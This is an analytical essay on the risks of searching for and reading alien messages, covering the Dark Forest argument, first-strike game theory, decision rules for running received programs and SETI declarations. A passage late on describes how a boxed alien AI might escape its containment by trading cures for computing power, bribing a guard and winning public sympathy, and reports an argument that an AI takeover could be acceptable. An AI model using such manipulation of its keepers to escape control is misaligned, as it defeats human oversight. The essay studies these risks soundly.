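In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent suggests that evolution on a cosmic scale might have removed most of the species that advertise themselves. Inhabited planets are probably valuable, far apart and hard to find, so a species that reveals its planet may attract competitors and lose it to them. If this has happened often enough, most survivors will be inconspicuous, whether or not they planned to be. Kent notes that some might have survived because they lacked the initiative to explore, or because nobody recognised them as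 living things.

Kent sees a difficulty with this idea, because an attacker that silences a conspicuous planet gives others a clue that somebody dangerous has arrived. The attacker might make the event look like self-destruction, but observers would grow suspicious if several neighbours seemed to destroy themselves in quick succession. If the fear of being noticed deterred every attacker, conspicuous species would be safe. Kent therefore claims only that selection might have greatly reduced conspicuousness, with different species taking different risks. He adds that even a cautious species might attack a conspicuous neighbour, for fear of the attention that neighbour would draw.

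Kent replies to the objection that an advanced civilization would have no use for Earth by arguing that conquest may require very little effort. A great power might not bother to send a fleet, but three bored students might conquer Earth during a holiday with borrowed laboratory equipment.

If Kent is right, a sender that transmits openly is probably unusual. It may be young and naive, as humanity was when it sent the Arecibo message, or too powerful to be afraid. It may also be a dying species with nothing left to lose, as Kipping suggests, or an automatic transmitter whose makers are gone. Only the powerful sender would be well placed to attack us, although any of them could send harmful content. The silence Kent set out to explain only weakly supports his theory, because we would also hear nothing if civilizations were rare or our searches were poor. He admits that no solution to the puzzle,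 including his own, inspires confidence.

### An estimate from human invasions

Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, estimated how common hostility is by assuming that other civilizations resemble ours. He counted 51 countries that had invaded another between 1915 and 2022. For each, he multiplied its share of all invasions by its share of world military spending. He added up the results, divided by the world's 195 countries and got 0.026 per cent, which he raised to 0.028 per cent to allow for uncertainty.

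He then extrapolated from trends over about 50 years, in which invasions had become rarer by 1.15 per cent a year and energy use had grown by 2.24 per cent a year. At that rate of growth, humanity would be using 10¹⁶ watts in about 260 years, the level he took to mark a civilization capable of travelling to nearby stars. If invasions kept declining until then, the 0.028 per cent would fall to 0.0014 per cent. Multiplying that by an upper estimate of 15,785 civilizations in the galaxy gives 0.22 malicious ones.

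Since the galaxy may have 40 billion habitable planets, a message sent to any one of them would be very unlikely to reach a malicious civilization. Caballero puts the chance at 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ per cent and says this is about a hundred times lower than the chance of an impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. His inputs give 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cent, a hundred times less than his figure. The comparison is also uneven, because he compares the risk from one message with the risk of an impact in one year.

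A more serious flaw is that the starting figure doesn't measure how warlike humanity is. If every country had invaded others twice as often, each country's share of the invasions would be the same, and so would the result. But the result depends heavily on the number of countries. If a single world government had carried out all the invasions and done all the military spending, the same method would give 100 per cent. The United States alone supplies about two thirds of the total.

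The final figure is tiny mostly because the chosen planet is probably uninhabited. Kent had already explained why that is the wrong number to use. A message that nobody receives does neither good nor harm, so the relevant probability is that the recipients would do harm, given that they exist. The same applies to a signal that reaches us, since somebody must have sent it. On Caballero's assumptions, that probability would be 0.0014 per cent, about 2.5 million times what his inputs give for a single message. But it describes a typical civilization, and the ones we hear from may not be typical.

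Better arithmetic would not help much, because the 51 countries all belong to one species with one history. Suppose we start with no idea what fraction of civilizations is hostile, and treat every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Humanity isn't clearly peaceful or clearly hostile, but even if we counted it as one clear case of a peaceful civilization, there would still be a 95 per cent probability that the true fraction was anywhere from about 1 to 84 per cent.

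It is also hard to know which human behaviour to extrapolate from. Caballero uses wars between states, in which both sides are human. A much older civilization might treat us more the way people treat farm animals, which would suggest a far higher risk, or the way people treat the microbes that may live on Mars.

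## Whether strangers who cannot read each other's aims should attack

A civilization that wishes nobody harm might still attack out of fear. If it can't tell whether a stranger is about to strike, striking first may look like the safer choice. The stranger can reason the same way, so each has good reason to fear the other. This means we couldn't work out how likely an attack is from the number of hostile civilizations alone, even if we had a reliable count.

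### The Dark Forest argument

The best-known version of this reasoning comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). Liu compares each civilization to an armed hunter creeping through a forest. If the hunter finds anyone else, "there's only one thing he can do: open fire and eliminate them" (quoted in National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*).

A character in the novel derives this rule from two axioms and two further ideas, which the encyclopedia article *Dark forest hypothesis* lists. Written as premises, they are:

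1. Survival is the first need of every civilization.
2. Civilizations keep expanding, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. Civilizations can't read each other's intentions. Even if two of them are peaceful, neither can be sure that the other is, or that the other believes it is. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. A weak civilization can become a strong one very quickly. Liu calls this a technological explosion.

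Therefore a civilization should hide, and should destroy any other that it finds.

The fourth premise explains why anyone would bother to destroy a weak civilization. Korhonen estimates that by the time an attack reached a neighbour 200 light-years away, the information behind it would be about 400 years old, and 400 years ago humans had no steam engines. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes an extreme case, a civilization that travels so close to the speed of light that less than an hour passes on board for every year in the rest of the galaxy. Two centuries of progress elsewhere would take about eight days of its own time. Such a civilization would have a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes that destroy possible rivals in advance.

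The premises alone don't show that strangers should attack. Ou (2026) rebuilt the argument as a formal game in *Dark Forest Theory* and checked the proofs with the software Lean. Two civilizations that put survival first and share limited resources could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if somebody enforced treaties between them, if attacks usually failed, or if they dealt with each other often enough to benefit from good behaviour. The argument therefore also depends on there being no authority, slow communication and an advantage to whoever strikes first. It hardly depends on the second premise, that resources are limited, which never enters Ou's equations and only makes hostility more plausible.

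*The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, identifies another unstated assumption, that civilizations are naturally hidden from each other. Earth fits this assumption poorly, because its air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and a distant observer could take that as a sign of life.

### How fear can lead to war

Theorists call this kind of situation a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would fight each other largely out of fear. Suppose civilizations A and B have found each other, and each must either wait or strike. The table gives invented figures for their chances of survival in per cent, with A's first.

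| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 100, 100 | 10, 80 |
| A strikes | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

A civilization that strikes a peaceful neighbour has only an 80 per cent chance of survival, because the strike may fail and provoke a reply. If both wait, neither has a reason to strike, since that would lower its chances from 100 per cent to 80. If both strike, neither has a reason to stop, since that would lower its chances from 40 per cent to 10. Peace and war are therefore both equilibria, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, though both would much prefer peace.

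A doesn't know whether B will strike. If the chance that B strikes is *r*, A's chance of survival, in per cent, is 100 − 90*r* if it waits and 80 − 40*r* if it strikes, so striking is better once *r* is above 40 per cent. If A thinks B is as likely to strike as not, waiting gives A a 55 per cent chance of survival and striking gives it 60 per cent. Game theorists call war the risk-dominant equilibrium here, because striking is the better choice when the other side is equally likely to strike or wait. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that players of such games who see the payoffs slightly inaccurately tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if both would be better off at the other equilibrium.

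Suppose that 10 per cent of civilizations are hostile and always strike. If A trusts every peaceful civilization to wait, *r* is 10 per cent and A should wait too. But if A thinks a peaceful stranger has more than a one in three chance of striking out of fear, *r* rises above 40 per cent and A should strike first. B may be reasoning the same way about A.

Liu's chain of suspicion suggests that this fear must keep growing. If the chance that a peaceful stranger strikes always equals the current estimate of the danger, the estimate rises from 10 per cent to 19 per cent, then 27 per cent, and eventually approaches certainty. Ou shows that this growth happens only if some peaceful civilizations would attack even when they saw almost no danger. If all of them have the 40 per cent threshold from the table, none would strike over a 10 per cent danger, so the estimate stays at 10 per cent. War remains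 possible if each side expects it for some other reason.

Ou concludes that Liu's advice to hide is stronger than the advice to strike. Hiding makes sense for a civilization that cares enormously about survival, if some others are hostile and broadcasting makes it easier to find. Striking is the safer choice only if strikes succeed often enough. In Ou's version of the game, with 10 per cent of civilizations hostile, that means more than about 45 per cent of the time.

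### Applying the trap to first contact

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that humanity could fall into this trap after finding another civilization. They start from the view that words get their meaning from how people use them. Someone can learn a wholly unknown language only by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do, which isn't possible when signals take decades or centuries to arrive. Neither side could then explain its intentions, and fear might push both toward attacking first, the risk-dominant strategy in the game the paper borrows from the Cold War. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival and that spreading information about another civilization's location would be dangerous. But they warn that it might be premature to conclude that we ought to attack first.

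The emphasis on translation seems misplaced. Even if two civilizations understood each other completely, each would still need a reason to believe the other, since a hostile one could claim to be friendly. The comparison with the Cold War is also doubtful, since the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other.

Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated a more unequal pair in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, in which a weak civilization might soon overtake a strong one. They scored destruction as −1 and varied the moral penalty for attacking. In the runs where each side reasoned about the other's reasoning, a strong civilization with no penalty always attacked. If both sides had a penalty of 0.1 and knew this about each other, the strong one never attacked, because it could work out that the weak one would have no reason to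 attack later, even after overtaking it. But if each thought there was an even chance that the other had no penalty, the strong one attacked in up to 23 per cent of cases.

The margin of error on that figure is almost 25 percentage points, so the simulation is weak evidence about how often fear would lead to an attack. The simulation also assumes that attacks arrive instantly and destroy a weaker target completely. Korhonen expects attackers to hold back because attacks are slow, may leave survivors and may be seen by others.

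### Reasons to expect restraint

Jebari later became more optimistic. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that finding one civilization nearby would suggest many more we haven't seen. For example, if we found one within 100 light-years and our part of the galaxy was typical, the galaxy would contain about two million. If civilizations in such a crowded galaxy attacked each other on sight, we would be unlikely to find a living neighbour. Something must be restraining them, and if both sides realise this, neither has much reason to strike first.

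This is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't identify the restraint. Civilizations might fear witnesses, obey some common law, or be unable to cross the distance, though distance wouldn't stop them from sending harmful messages. The neighbour and humanity might also be two young civilizations that nobody has attacked yet. The argument works only if both sides accept it. In the example above, each would have to believe that the chance of the other striking was below 40 per cent.

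The philosopher Steven Firth objects to the trap itself. According to Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity*, he argued in a 2023 paper that it arises because both sides put safety before everything else. We would know more about another civilization than the trap assumes, since it would have evolved under the same physics as us and would have needed a good deal of cooperation to build advanced technology. Both sides could gain a lot from contact, and Firth thinks both would probably know it.

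Suppose peaceful contact adds 30 points to each side's score in the table, so that each scores 130 if both wait. Striking is then better only if *r* is above 62.5 per cent. At 50 per cent, waiting scores an average of 70 and striking 60. Anyone who accepts Liu's first premise will reject this calculation, because on that premise no benefit can make up for a lower chance of survival. A sender far ahead of humanity might also have little to gain from us. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* adds that we probably can't predict what another civilization would find rational without knowing how much risk it would accept, and that the civilization may contain many institutions that disagree.

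Firth also objects that the trap treats the two parties as equals. Alt Propulsion's *The Axioms Of First Contact With Extraterrestrials*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that he thinks humans and extraterrestrials are unlikely to be equals. He is probably right, but inequality is only partly reassuring, because a civilization that we can't hurt has little to lose by striking us, even if it has no need to do so in self-defence today.

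### Whether a message can prove good intentions

Peaceful parties may be able to show that they are peaceful. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Kydd (2000) analyses costly signals, actions that a trustworthy party would take but an untrustworthy one would find too burdensome or risky. He finds that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

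A large sacrifice does not by itself show that a party is peaceful, because a hostile party may gain more from being trusted. Suppose trust is worth 20 points to a peaceful party and 30 to a hostile one, which could use it to catch its victim off guard. If sending a signal means losing 10 points, both will send it, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If it means losing 25, only the hostile party will send it. A useful signal has to take less than 20 points from the peaceful party and more than 30 from the hostile one. Disarmament can work this way, because an aggressor that gives up its weapons also gives up its plans. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade the West would have found it much harder to make those cuts.

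Some scholars of international relations, known as offensive realists, reply that states have to assume the worst about each other anyway. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) reports laboratory experiments that tested Kydd's model and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. However, people in a laboratory don't risk extinction or wait centuries for an answer.

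Sending a message across space is weak evidence that the sender is peaceful. The energy and money required don't separate peaceful senders from hostile ones, because even humans could afford a beacon. The risk of revealing itself, which might resemble the risk-taking Kydd describes, doesn't separate them either, because a hostile sender that wanted strangers to run its program would also have to reveal itself. A powerful sender might have little to fear, and one using an expendable transmitter far from home would have nothing to fear. Telling humans its location would also risk little, since we couldn't attack it.

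People might learn more about a sender from the content of its message than from the fact that it sent one. A sender could limit itself to plain text and simple pictures that people can study on paper. A friendly sender would lose some efficiency by doing this, but a sender that planned to do harm through a program would lose its means of attack. This comes close to what Kydd requires. Such a message would still prove little about what the sender might transmit later, and it wouldn't rule out harm through persuasion or dangerous knowledge.

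### Parties that nobody has seen

Most of these arguments consider only two civilizations. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen analyses of whether to strike a stranger first, nine about civilizations in space and seven from the study of human conflict. Ten assume that everyone knows who all the players are. The other six allow for unseen parties, but only in informal arguments, simulations, or games where attacks and replies arrive instantly. Dam didn't choose the sixteen at random, so the count is weak evidence about the wider literature.

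Dam's own model has what the paper calls an open roster, meaning that no civilization can be sure it knows of all the others. A civilization has located a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The first civilization wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. An unseen civilization might attack it, help it or strike the neighbour, possibly in response to what the first civilization chooses.

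Three quantities matter:

- *n* is the number of steps after the first.
- *a* is the civilization's chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it.
- *m* is the number of extra steps it can expect from its best choice, compared with an alternative, if no unseen party acts.

The best choice remains better than the alternative under every belief about the unseen parties only if the chance that one of them acts is no more than

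*m*/(*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

Dam works through an example in which the neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack in each of the two steps after the first, so *n* is 2. The civilization has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a quiet step. Each of its strikes has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the aggressor, and each of the aggressor's attacks has a 99 per cent chance of destroying the civilization. The table shows the chance that the civilization still exists at the start of each step if no unseen party acts.

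| Choice | First step | Second step | Third step | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 1 | 0.9 | 0.730 | 2.63 |
| Do neither | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |

The choices differ only in the third step. A civilization that did nothing is very unlikely to survive the aggressor's attack during the second step, while one that struck has probably destroyed the aggressor by then. Striking is better by *m* = 0.722 steps.

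In the worst possible case for striking, an unseen civilization destroys the aggressor before it can attack, then protects us if we did nothing but attacks us if we struck. Striking gives only about 1.9 expected steps, and doing nothing gives almost 2.8. The difference of 0.9 is *a*(*n* − 1), so the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

If the chance that an unseen party acts is 30 per cent, striking is still better by at least 0.24 steps on average. If the chance is 60 per cent and the unseen party acts in the worst way for striking, doing neither is better by about 0.25 steps. The theorem shows only that, above the threshold, a civilization cannot justify striking without some assumption about unseen parties. A civilization that thought they would behave the same whatever it did might still be right to strike.

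The threshold is always below one half if an unseen party could be close enough to reply by the next step, and Dam argues that nobody can rule this out. In the same example, the threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over two hundred, because unseen parties have more time to make a difference. It rises from 0.445 to 0.471 if unseen parties never help. With six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen party's reply could arrive before the fifth.

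Dam also shows that a strike can accidentally protect the civilization that makes it. Suppose a strong attacker has found a civilization and is deciding whether to use its only attack there or elsewhere. If the civilization strikes its neighbour, the flash reveals it to a weak attacker, which attacks at once. The strong attacker now thinks its target is a little less likely to survive, so it attacks elsewhere. In Dam's example, the civilization can expect to last 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes, but only 1.97 if it does nothing.

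Dam recommends no course. The result limits arguments for collaborating or staying quiet as much as arguments for striking. The only exception is a civilization that knows every other choice would destroy it. The result does not refute Liu's argument, since a civilization with definite beliefs about who else exists could still have good reason to attack. But a civilization that fears unseen strangers has to consider that they may see the attack. *The Dark Forest Rule* (Yu 2015) revises Liu's rule for this reason and recommends concealment without attack.

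Even civilizations that agree a planet should be destroyed may each prefer to leave the attack to the others. Navarro and Pereau, in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, consider a discovered planet that any of many civilizations could destroy. As the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the attacker's loss from attacking and *v* is the value of having the planet gone. If *c* is a tenth of *v*, that chance approaches 90 per cent. It does not approach 100 per cent, because each civilization becomes more likely to wait for another to attack.

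### A receiver that cannot strike back

Humans can't attack a sender hundreds of light-years away, so these games don't help us decide whether to strike. They are useful mainly for working out what the sender might want. Such a sender has nothing to fear from us now, so its only defensive reason to attack is that we might grow into a threat later.

Ou's simulations suggest that being weak might not protect us. In a model where civilizations grow and learn from what they see, those that were not hostile struck 68 per cent of the civilizations they found that were at least five times weaker. They struck only 1 per cent of their equals and nobody stronger. But Ou chose the settings, and the result depends on attackers losing almost nothing by striking. When the loss from making a strike rose from 0.05 per cent to 5 per cent of the loss from extinction, such attacks almost stopped. In a simpler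 model without growth, striking nearly died out. Civilizations in that model mostly found others that hadn't found them, so attacking removed few real threats and gave away the attacker's position.

A civilization that followed the Dark Forest argument would hide, and if it decided to destroy us, it would do so without warning. A message is therefore evidence that its sender doesn't follow the argument, for much the same reason that the easier-means argument gives. Suppose 1,000 civilizations follow the argument and one of them transmits, while another 1,000 don't follow it and 100 of them transmit. Only one of the 101 signals then comes from a civilization that follows the argument.

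The main exception is a lure. A hunter could leave a transmitter far from home and watch for anyone who answered. If one hunter in fifty did this, hunters would send 20 more signals and account for about 17 per cent of all signals. A lure would need no content, since any reply would reveal where the receivers are.

If a beacon has been running for thousands of years and its makers are still alive, other hunters are probably rare near them or unable to reach them. But we couldn't tell from the signal alone whether its makers are still alive.

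## Deciding what to do with a message from an unknown sender

The recipients of a message will have to choose what to do with it without knowing who sent it. They could destroy it, study it on paper, run any program it contains, or publish it and let other people decide. They could also keep it and wait, which is easy to forget when comparing the message's dangers with its benefits.

### The worst case and the expected value

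Hippke and Learned say that a risk-averse receiver would have to destroy a complex message, since nobody can certify that it is harmless. But they believe that the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, so they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message.

The two conclusions come from different ways of choosing. Someone who reasons from the worst case picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Running an alien program could end in extinction. If the worst result of destroying the message is that life goes on as before, this person would destroy it, however unlikely extinction is. Someone who reasons from expected value multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, so a small enough risk can be worth taking.

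Worst-case reasoning clearly favours destroying the message only if humanity is safe without it. But a war, a disease or an AI of our own making might kill everyone, and the message might have contained a way to prevent it. Since destroying the message could also end in extinction, comparing worst cases no longer favours either option.

Hippke and Learned call the risk "very small" but give no numbers, and with a possible loss this large, we need numbers to judge whether reading the message is worth it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cure would save an expected 10,000 lives in its first year, and reading would be worth the risk. But if extinction would also prevent a trillion future people from living, and we count them equally, the expected loss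 rises to about a million lives. At 10,000 expected lives a year, the chance of a cure would take a century to make up for that.

Turchin mentions that the astronomer Alan Penny accepted that listening might be dangerous but saw no reason to stop, because nobody can determine the probability of harm. This is unconvincing, since nobody can determine the probability of a benefit either. A decision to keep listening still relies on a rough guess that the benefits outweigh the possible harm.

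### When running a program would improve our chances

Turchin considers a case in which humanity could go extinct whether or not it runs a program sent in a message. Suppose that 99 per cent of young civilizations die out, so humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving unaided. The program has a 50 per cent chance of saving humanity and a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Running it would raise the chance of survival from 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

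Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives without the program and *g* the chance that the program saves it. If the program would either save us or kill us, people who care only about survival should run it only if *g* is greater than *p*.

A real program might well do neither. Let *k* be the chance that it kills everyone. With probability 1 − *g* − *k* it makes no difference, and humanity is left with its original chance *p*. The chance of survival after running the program is then

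*g* + (1 − *g* − *k*)*p*

This is greater than *p* only if

*g*/*k* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

Running the program makes sense only if we are more likely to survive with it than without it.

| Chance of surviving unaided | Chance after running Turchin's program | Odds of saving to killing that would justify running a program |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | Better than 1 to 99 |
| 10% | 50% | Better than 1 to 9 |
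| 50% | 50% | Better than 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 50% | Better than 9 to 1 |
| 99% | 50% | Better than 99 to 1 |

As the table shows, the fiftyfold gain depends on the assumption that humanity has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving unaided. If that chance is 50 per cent, running the same program gains nothing, and if it is 90 per cent, running the program nearly halves it. Turchin gives the 1 per cent figure as an illustration and doesn't argue that it is our actual chance.

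A friendly message also won't necessarily save anybody. Suppose 90 per cent of messages are friendly and 10 per cent carry programs that would kill us, but most of the friendly ones contain only history and art, and just 5 per cent of all messages would prevent our extinction. Then *g* is 5 per cent and *k* is 10 per cent, and running an unknown program makes sense only if our chance of surviving unaided is below one third. Turchin's figure of 50 per cent for *g* is hard to reconcile with his own view that self-copying messages should outnumber all others. If that view is right, *g* is probably much lower.

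Receiving a message could also change our estimate of *p*. Turchin argues that attacking by signal works best where most young civilizations die out, because if more survived, they would spread and the nearest attacker would be close enough to come in person. A hostile message would therefore be evidence that our own prospects are poor. He suggests that this makes the attack less dangerous, since it might leave us some chance of survival. But if we knew the message was an attack, our estimate of *g* would fall too, probably by more.

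Even a harmless message might be bad news. A participant in *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, an online discussion, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that discovering advanced life elsewhere should make us expect a disaster in our own future. If civilizations arise easily but the sky looks empty, something may destroy most of them after they reach our stage.

The receivers shouldn't let the sender tell them what *p* is. A sender that wants its program run has a strong reason to persuade them that they are doomed without it. One of Turchin's examples of bait is a warning about an approaching enemy. He also imagines a message that warns that an experiment with some particle would destroy the planet. The warning could save humanity, or it could be a lie meant to keep humans from a useful technology. It would be safer for people to estimate their chances before they read the message.

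### Waiting and reading without running

Turchin's rule compares running the program now with never running it, which leaves out the option of waiting. People can't undo a decision to run the program, but if they store the message, they can still run the program in ten years, when they may know more about the message.

Suppose again that the program is equally likely to save us or kill us. We can wait and study it, at a 5 per cent risk of dying out from some other cause in the meantime. At the end, a test tells us whether the program is good or bad and is right 90 per cent of the time. (The test doesn't have to certify anything, only to do better than a guess.)

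| Chance of surviving unaided | Never run it | Run it now | Wait, test, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

If we have an even chance of surviving unaided, waiting is by far the best choice. We would survive the wait and then run a good program 42.75 per cent of the time. In the half of cases where the test result was "bad", we would not run the program and would keep our ordinary chance of survival, which adds another 25 percentage points.

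If our chance of surviving unaided is only 1 per cent, waiting is slightly worse than running the program at once. Even a program that fails the test has a 10 per cent chance of being good, so we would run it whatever the result, and waiting would gain us nothing. If our chance is 90 per cent, we would never run the program, because even one that passes the test isn't safe enough. On these figures, waiting is best if our chance is between about 14.5 and 85.5 per cent.

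Turchin recommends postponing the search for signals until humanity has built a powerful AI that could screen messages, much as antivirus software screens files. In 2018, he thought this might take only a few decades. Panov told him that a postponement wouldn't work and that a single controlled international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin also admits that an alien AI with millions of years more development might trick ours.

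One participant in *X-risks of SETI and METI?* tentatively supports holding off for a more general reason: once people know that aliens exist, they can't unlearn it, and the knowledge itself might do harm. This argument is weaker than the case for not running a program, because it would apply to almost any important discovery, and people can't learn how risky it is to look without looking.

Receivers could learn a good deal from a message without running any code it contains. Even if the message were too long to study in full on paper, they could find out which parts are pictures and which are code, whether the code is short enough to analyse, and what the sender chose to describe.

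The recipients could also run the program in isolation. Hippke and Learned imagine a very careful attempt, in which a small government group builds a computer on the Moon, surrounds it with remotely controlled fusion bombs and lets the alien AI communicate only by text. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for a 10 per cent increase in computing power. Accepting such an attractive offer would make the next bargain easier. The AI might instead talk at night to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer, and offer a cure in return for a favour. If the public found out about the AI, a movement might form to free it, and a democratic government might find it hard to refuse.

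They conclude that the AI will eventually get out because there is some chance of escape in every period. That is true only if the chance stays high enough and the experiment never ends. With a 1 per cent chance of escape each year, the AI would have a 63 per cent chance of escaping within a century. If the group destroyed the computer after one year, as the bombs would allow, the chance would be 1 per cent. A short experiment could still go wrong because of what it produced, since the cure might be a design for tiny machines that nobody understood. But people could keep such a design on paper and decide later whether to build the machines.

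All these calculations assume a single decision-maker, but waiting works only if everyone who has the program waits. If thousands of groups have a copy, one of them will almost certainly run it.

### Whether an alien AI's takeover could be acceptable

The rule about *g* and *p* treats being saved by an alien AI as equal to saving ourselves. But a program powerful enough to protect humanity from extinction might well take control of Earth. Paul Christiano has argued that in some circumstances we should be content with that outcome.

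Christiano's argument applies if humanity is likely to build a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. An alien message might then be what he calls a "hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. The result is bad if the aliens also lost control of their AI. But if they built one that shares their values, Christiano thinks we should be happy for it to take over Earth. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know which of the two species they would belong to, would rather have one species' values survive than neither's.

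He adds a stranger reason, acausal trade, which means cooperation between parties that can't communicate. If two civilizations reason in similar ways, each can take its own willingness to help as evidence that the other would be willing too. By accepting friendly alien AIs, a civilization might make others more likely to accept its own.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, is sceptical. In a related exchange about which AIs would make good successors to humanity, he asked whether Christiano was counting the same intuition twice. A person might value aliens' welfare for its own sake and also give weight to the benefits of cooperating with them. If both reasons come from one feeling that we should treat others as we want them to treat us, adding them would make us too generous. Christiano replied that the feeling came before any division into two reasons, and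 allowed that some double counting was possible.

Christiano strongly prefers an AI aligned with human wishes, because people could then keep thinking about what they value before doing anything irreversible. He warns that an AI may be more like a corporation than a child we have raised, and that it could be very good at attracting undeserved sympathy. He calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI.

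The rule can account for this disagreement with one more number, *v*, which is the value of a future run by a friendly alien AI as a fraction of the value of a good future that humanity reaches by itself. Running the program is worthwhile only if *g* × *v* is greater than *p*. A good successor in Christiano's sense has a *v* of at least 0.9. With *g* at 50 per cent, someone who puts *v* at 0.9 would run the program if humanity's own chance was below 45 per cent, while someone who puts *v* at 0.25 would run it only if that chance was below 12.5 per cent. In Turchin's case, with *p* at 1 per cent, both would run it, because any *v* above 0.02 is enough.

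*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* repeats Christiano's argument and concludes that listening has a positive expected value if we expect to build a misaligned AI. But this requires that the senders are more likely than we are to have aligned their AI, and the civilizations that send takeover programs may not be typical. Suppose 30 per cent of civilizations align their AI and we have only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Suppose also that one in ten of the successful civilizations would send strangers a program that takes over the recipients' planet, and that half of the misaligned AIs would. A hundred civilizations would then produce three friendly programs and 35 unfriendly ones, so the chance that a given program is friendly would be about 8 per cent, which is lower than our own 10 per cent chance of success. A considerate civilization might well refuse to send such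 a program, as Hippke and Learned say humanity should.

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* also recommends warning other civilizations not to run or build anything described in a message from Earth until they have somehow verified that no malicious AI controls it. If every civilization followed this advice, hostile programs would stop spreading, but friendly programs could not rescue anyone.

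### Barnett's estimate

These calculations apply once a message has arrived. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its long-term effects, has estimated the risk without assuming that one will. In 2022 he put the chance that listening leads to human extinction within the next 1,000 years at about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

To make the estimate, he first considered reasons to think the risk is minimal. For example, expanding civilizations may travel almost as fast as their signals, or any civilization near enough to send us a message should already be visible. He was 99 per cent confident that at least one of these reasons is right. If none is, he put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Multiplying that by the remaining 1 per cent gives 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, or an average of one to two in a million a year.

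Barnett calls the estimate "highly non-robust", and small changes in his confidence change it greatly. If he were 95 per cent confident instead of 99, the risk would be 0.5 to 1 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it would be 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. He also treats minimal risk as zero. If the chance of extinction in the cases he sets aside were 0.1 per cent, the total would be 0.2 to 0.3 per cent.

Somebody holding a real message couldn't use his figure, because it is low mainly because a dangerous message will probably never reach us. For example, if the chance of receiving any message in the next 1,000 years were 1 per cent, his figure would imply a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction if one arrived. A rule for handling messages has to be good enough for that situation, even if it is rare.

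Barnett thinks a ban on SETI is unrealistic but favours a review before anyone publishes a message. A commenter in *Could a single alien message destroy us* objects that hardly any messages would be both dangerous enough to kill us and crude enough for a panel of human experts to notice the danger, and that a review would delay the benefits of alien technology. The first objection is strong if the panel has to see through a trick, but a panel that held back every program by default would only have to recognise that a message contained a program. Holding programs back would do less good if other people could receive the same message themselves.

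### The Academy's declarations

The closest thing to an international policy is a series of voluntary declarations. The first was the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). The SETI League reported that the Academy's SETI group adopted a shorter version in Prague on 30 September 2010. The SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection* gives the full text.

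On 5 June 2026, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that it had ratified a new version of its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), the first major revision in more than 15 years. The final text is dated 1 June and replaces the 2010 version.

| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Prompt, open and wide, once confirmed | Full report to the public, scientists and the UN, once confirmed | The same, with a peer-reviewed report |
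| Content of the signal | Recordings available to scientists | Report includes any content found | Report includes any content found and the underlying data |
| Storage | Permanent, where feasible | Permanent, where feasible | Secure, in at least two places far apart, where feasible |
| Replies | None before international consultations | None without the guidance and consent of a body such as the UN | None while consultations through the UN and similar bodies are pending |
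| Dangerous content | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

A September 2025 draft, in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), has the same provisions on openness, storage and replies. The later changes were small. For example, the draft gave discoverers the privilege but not the obligation to make the first announcement, and they now have the "opportunity" to do so.

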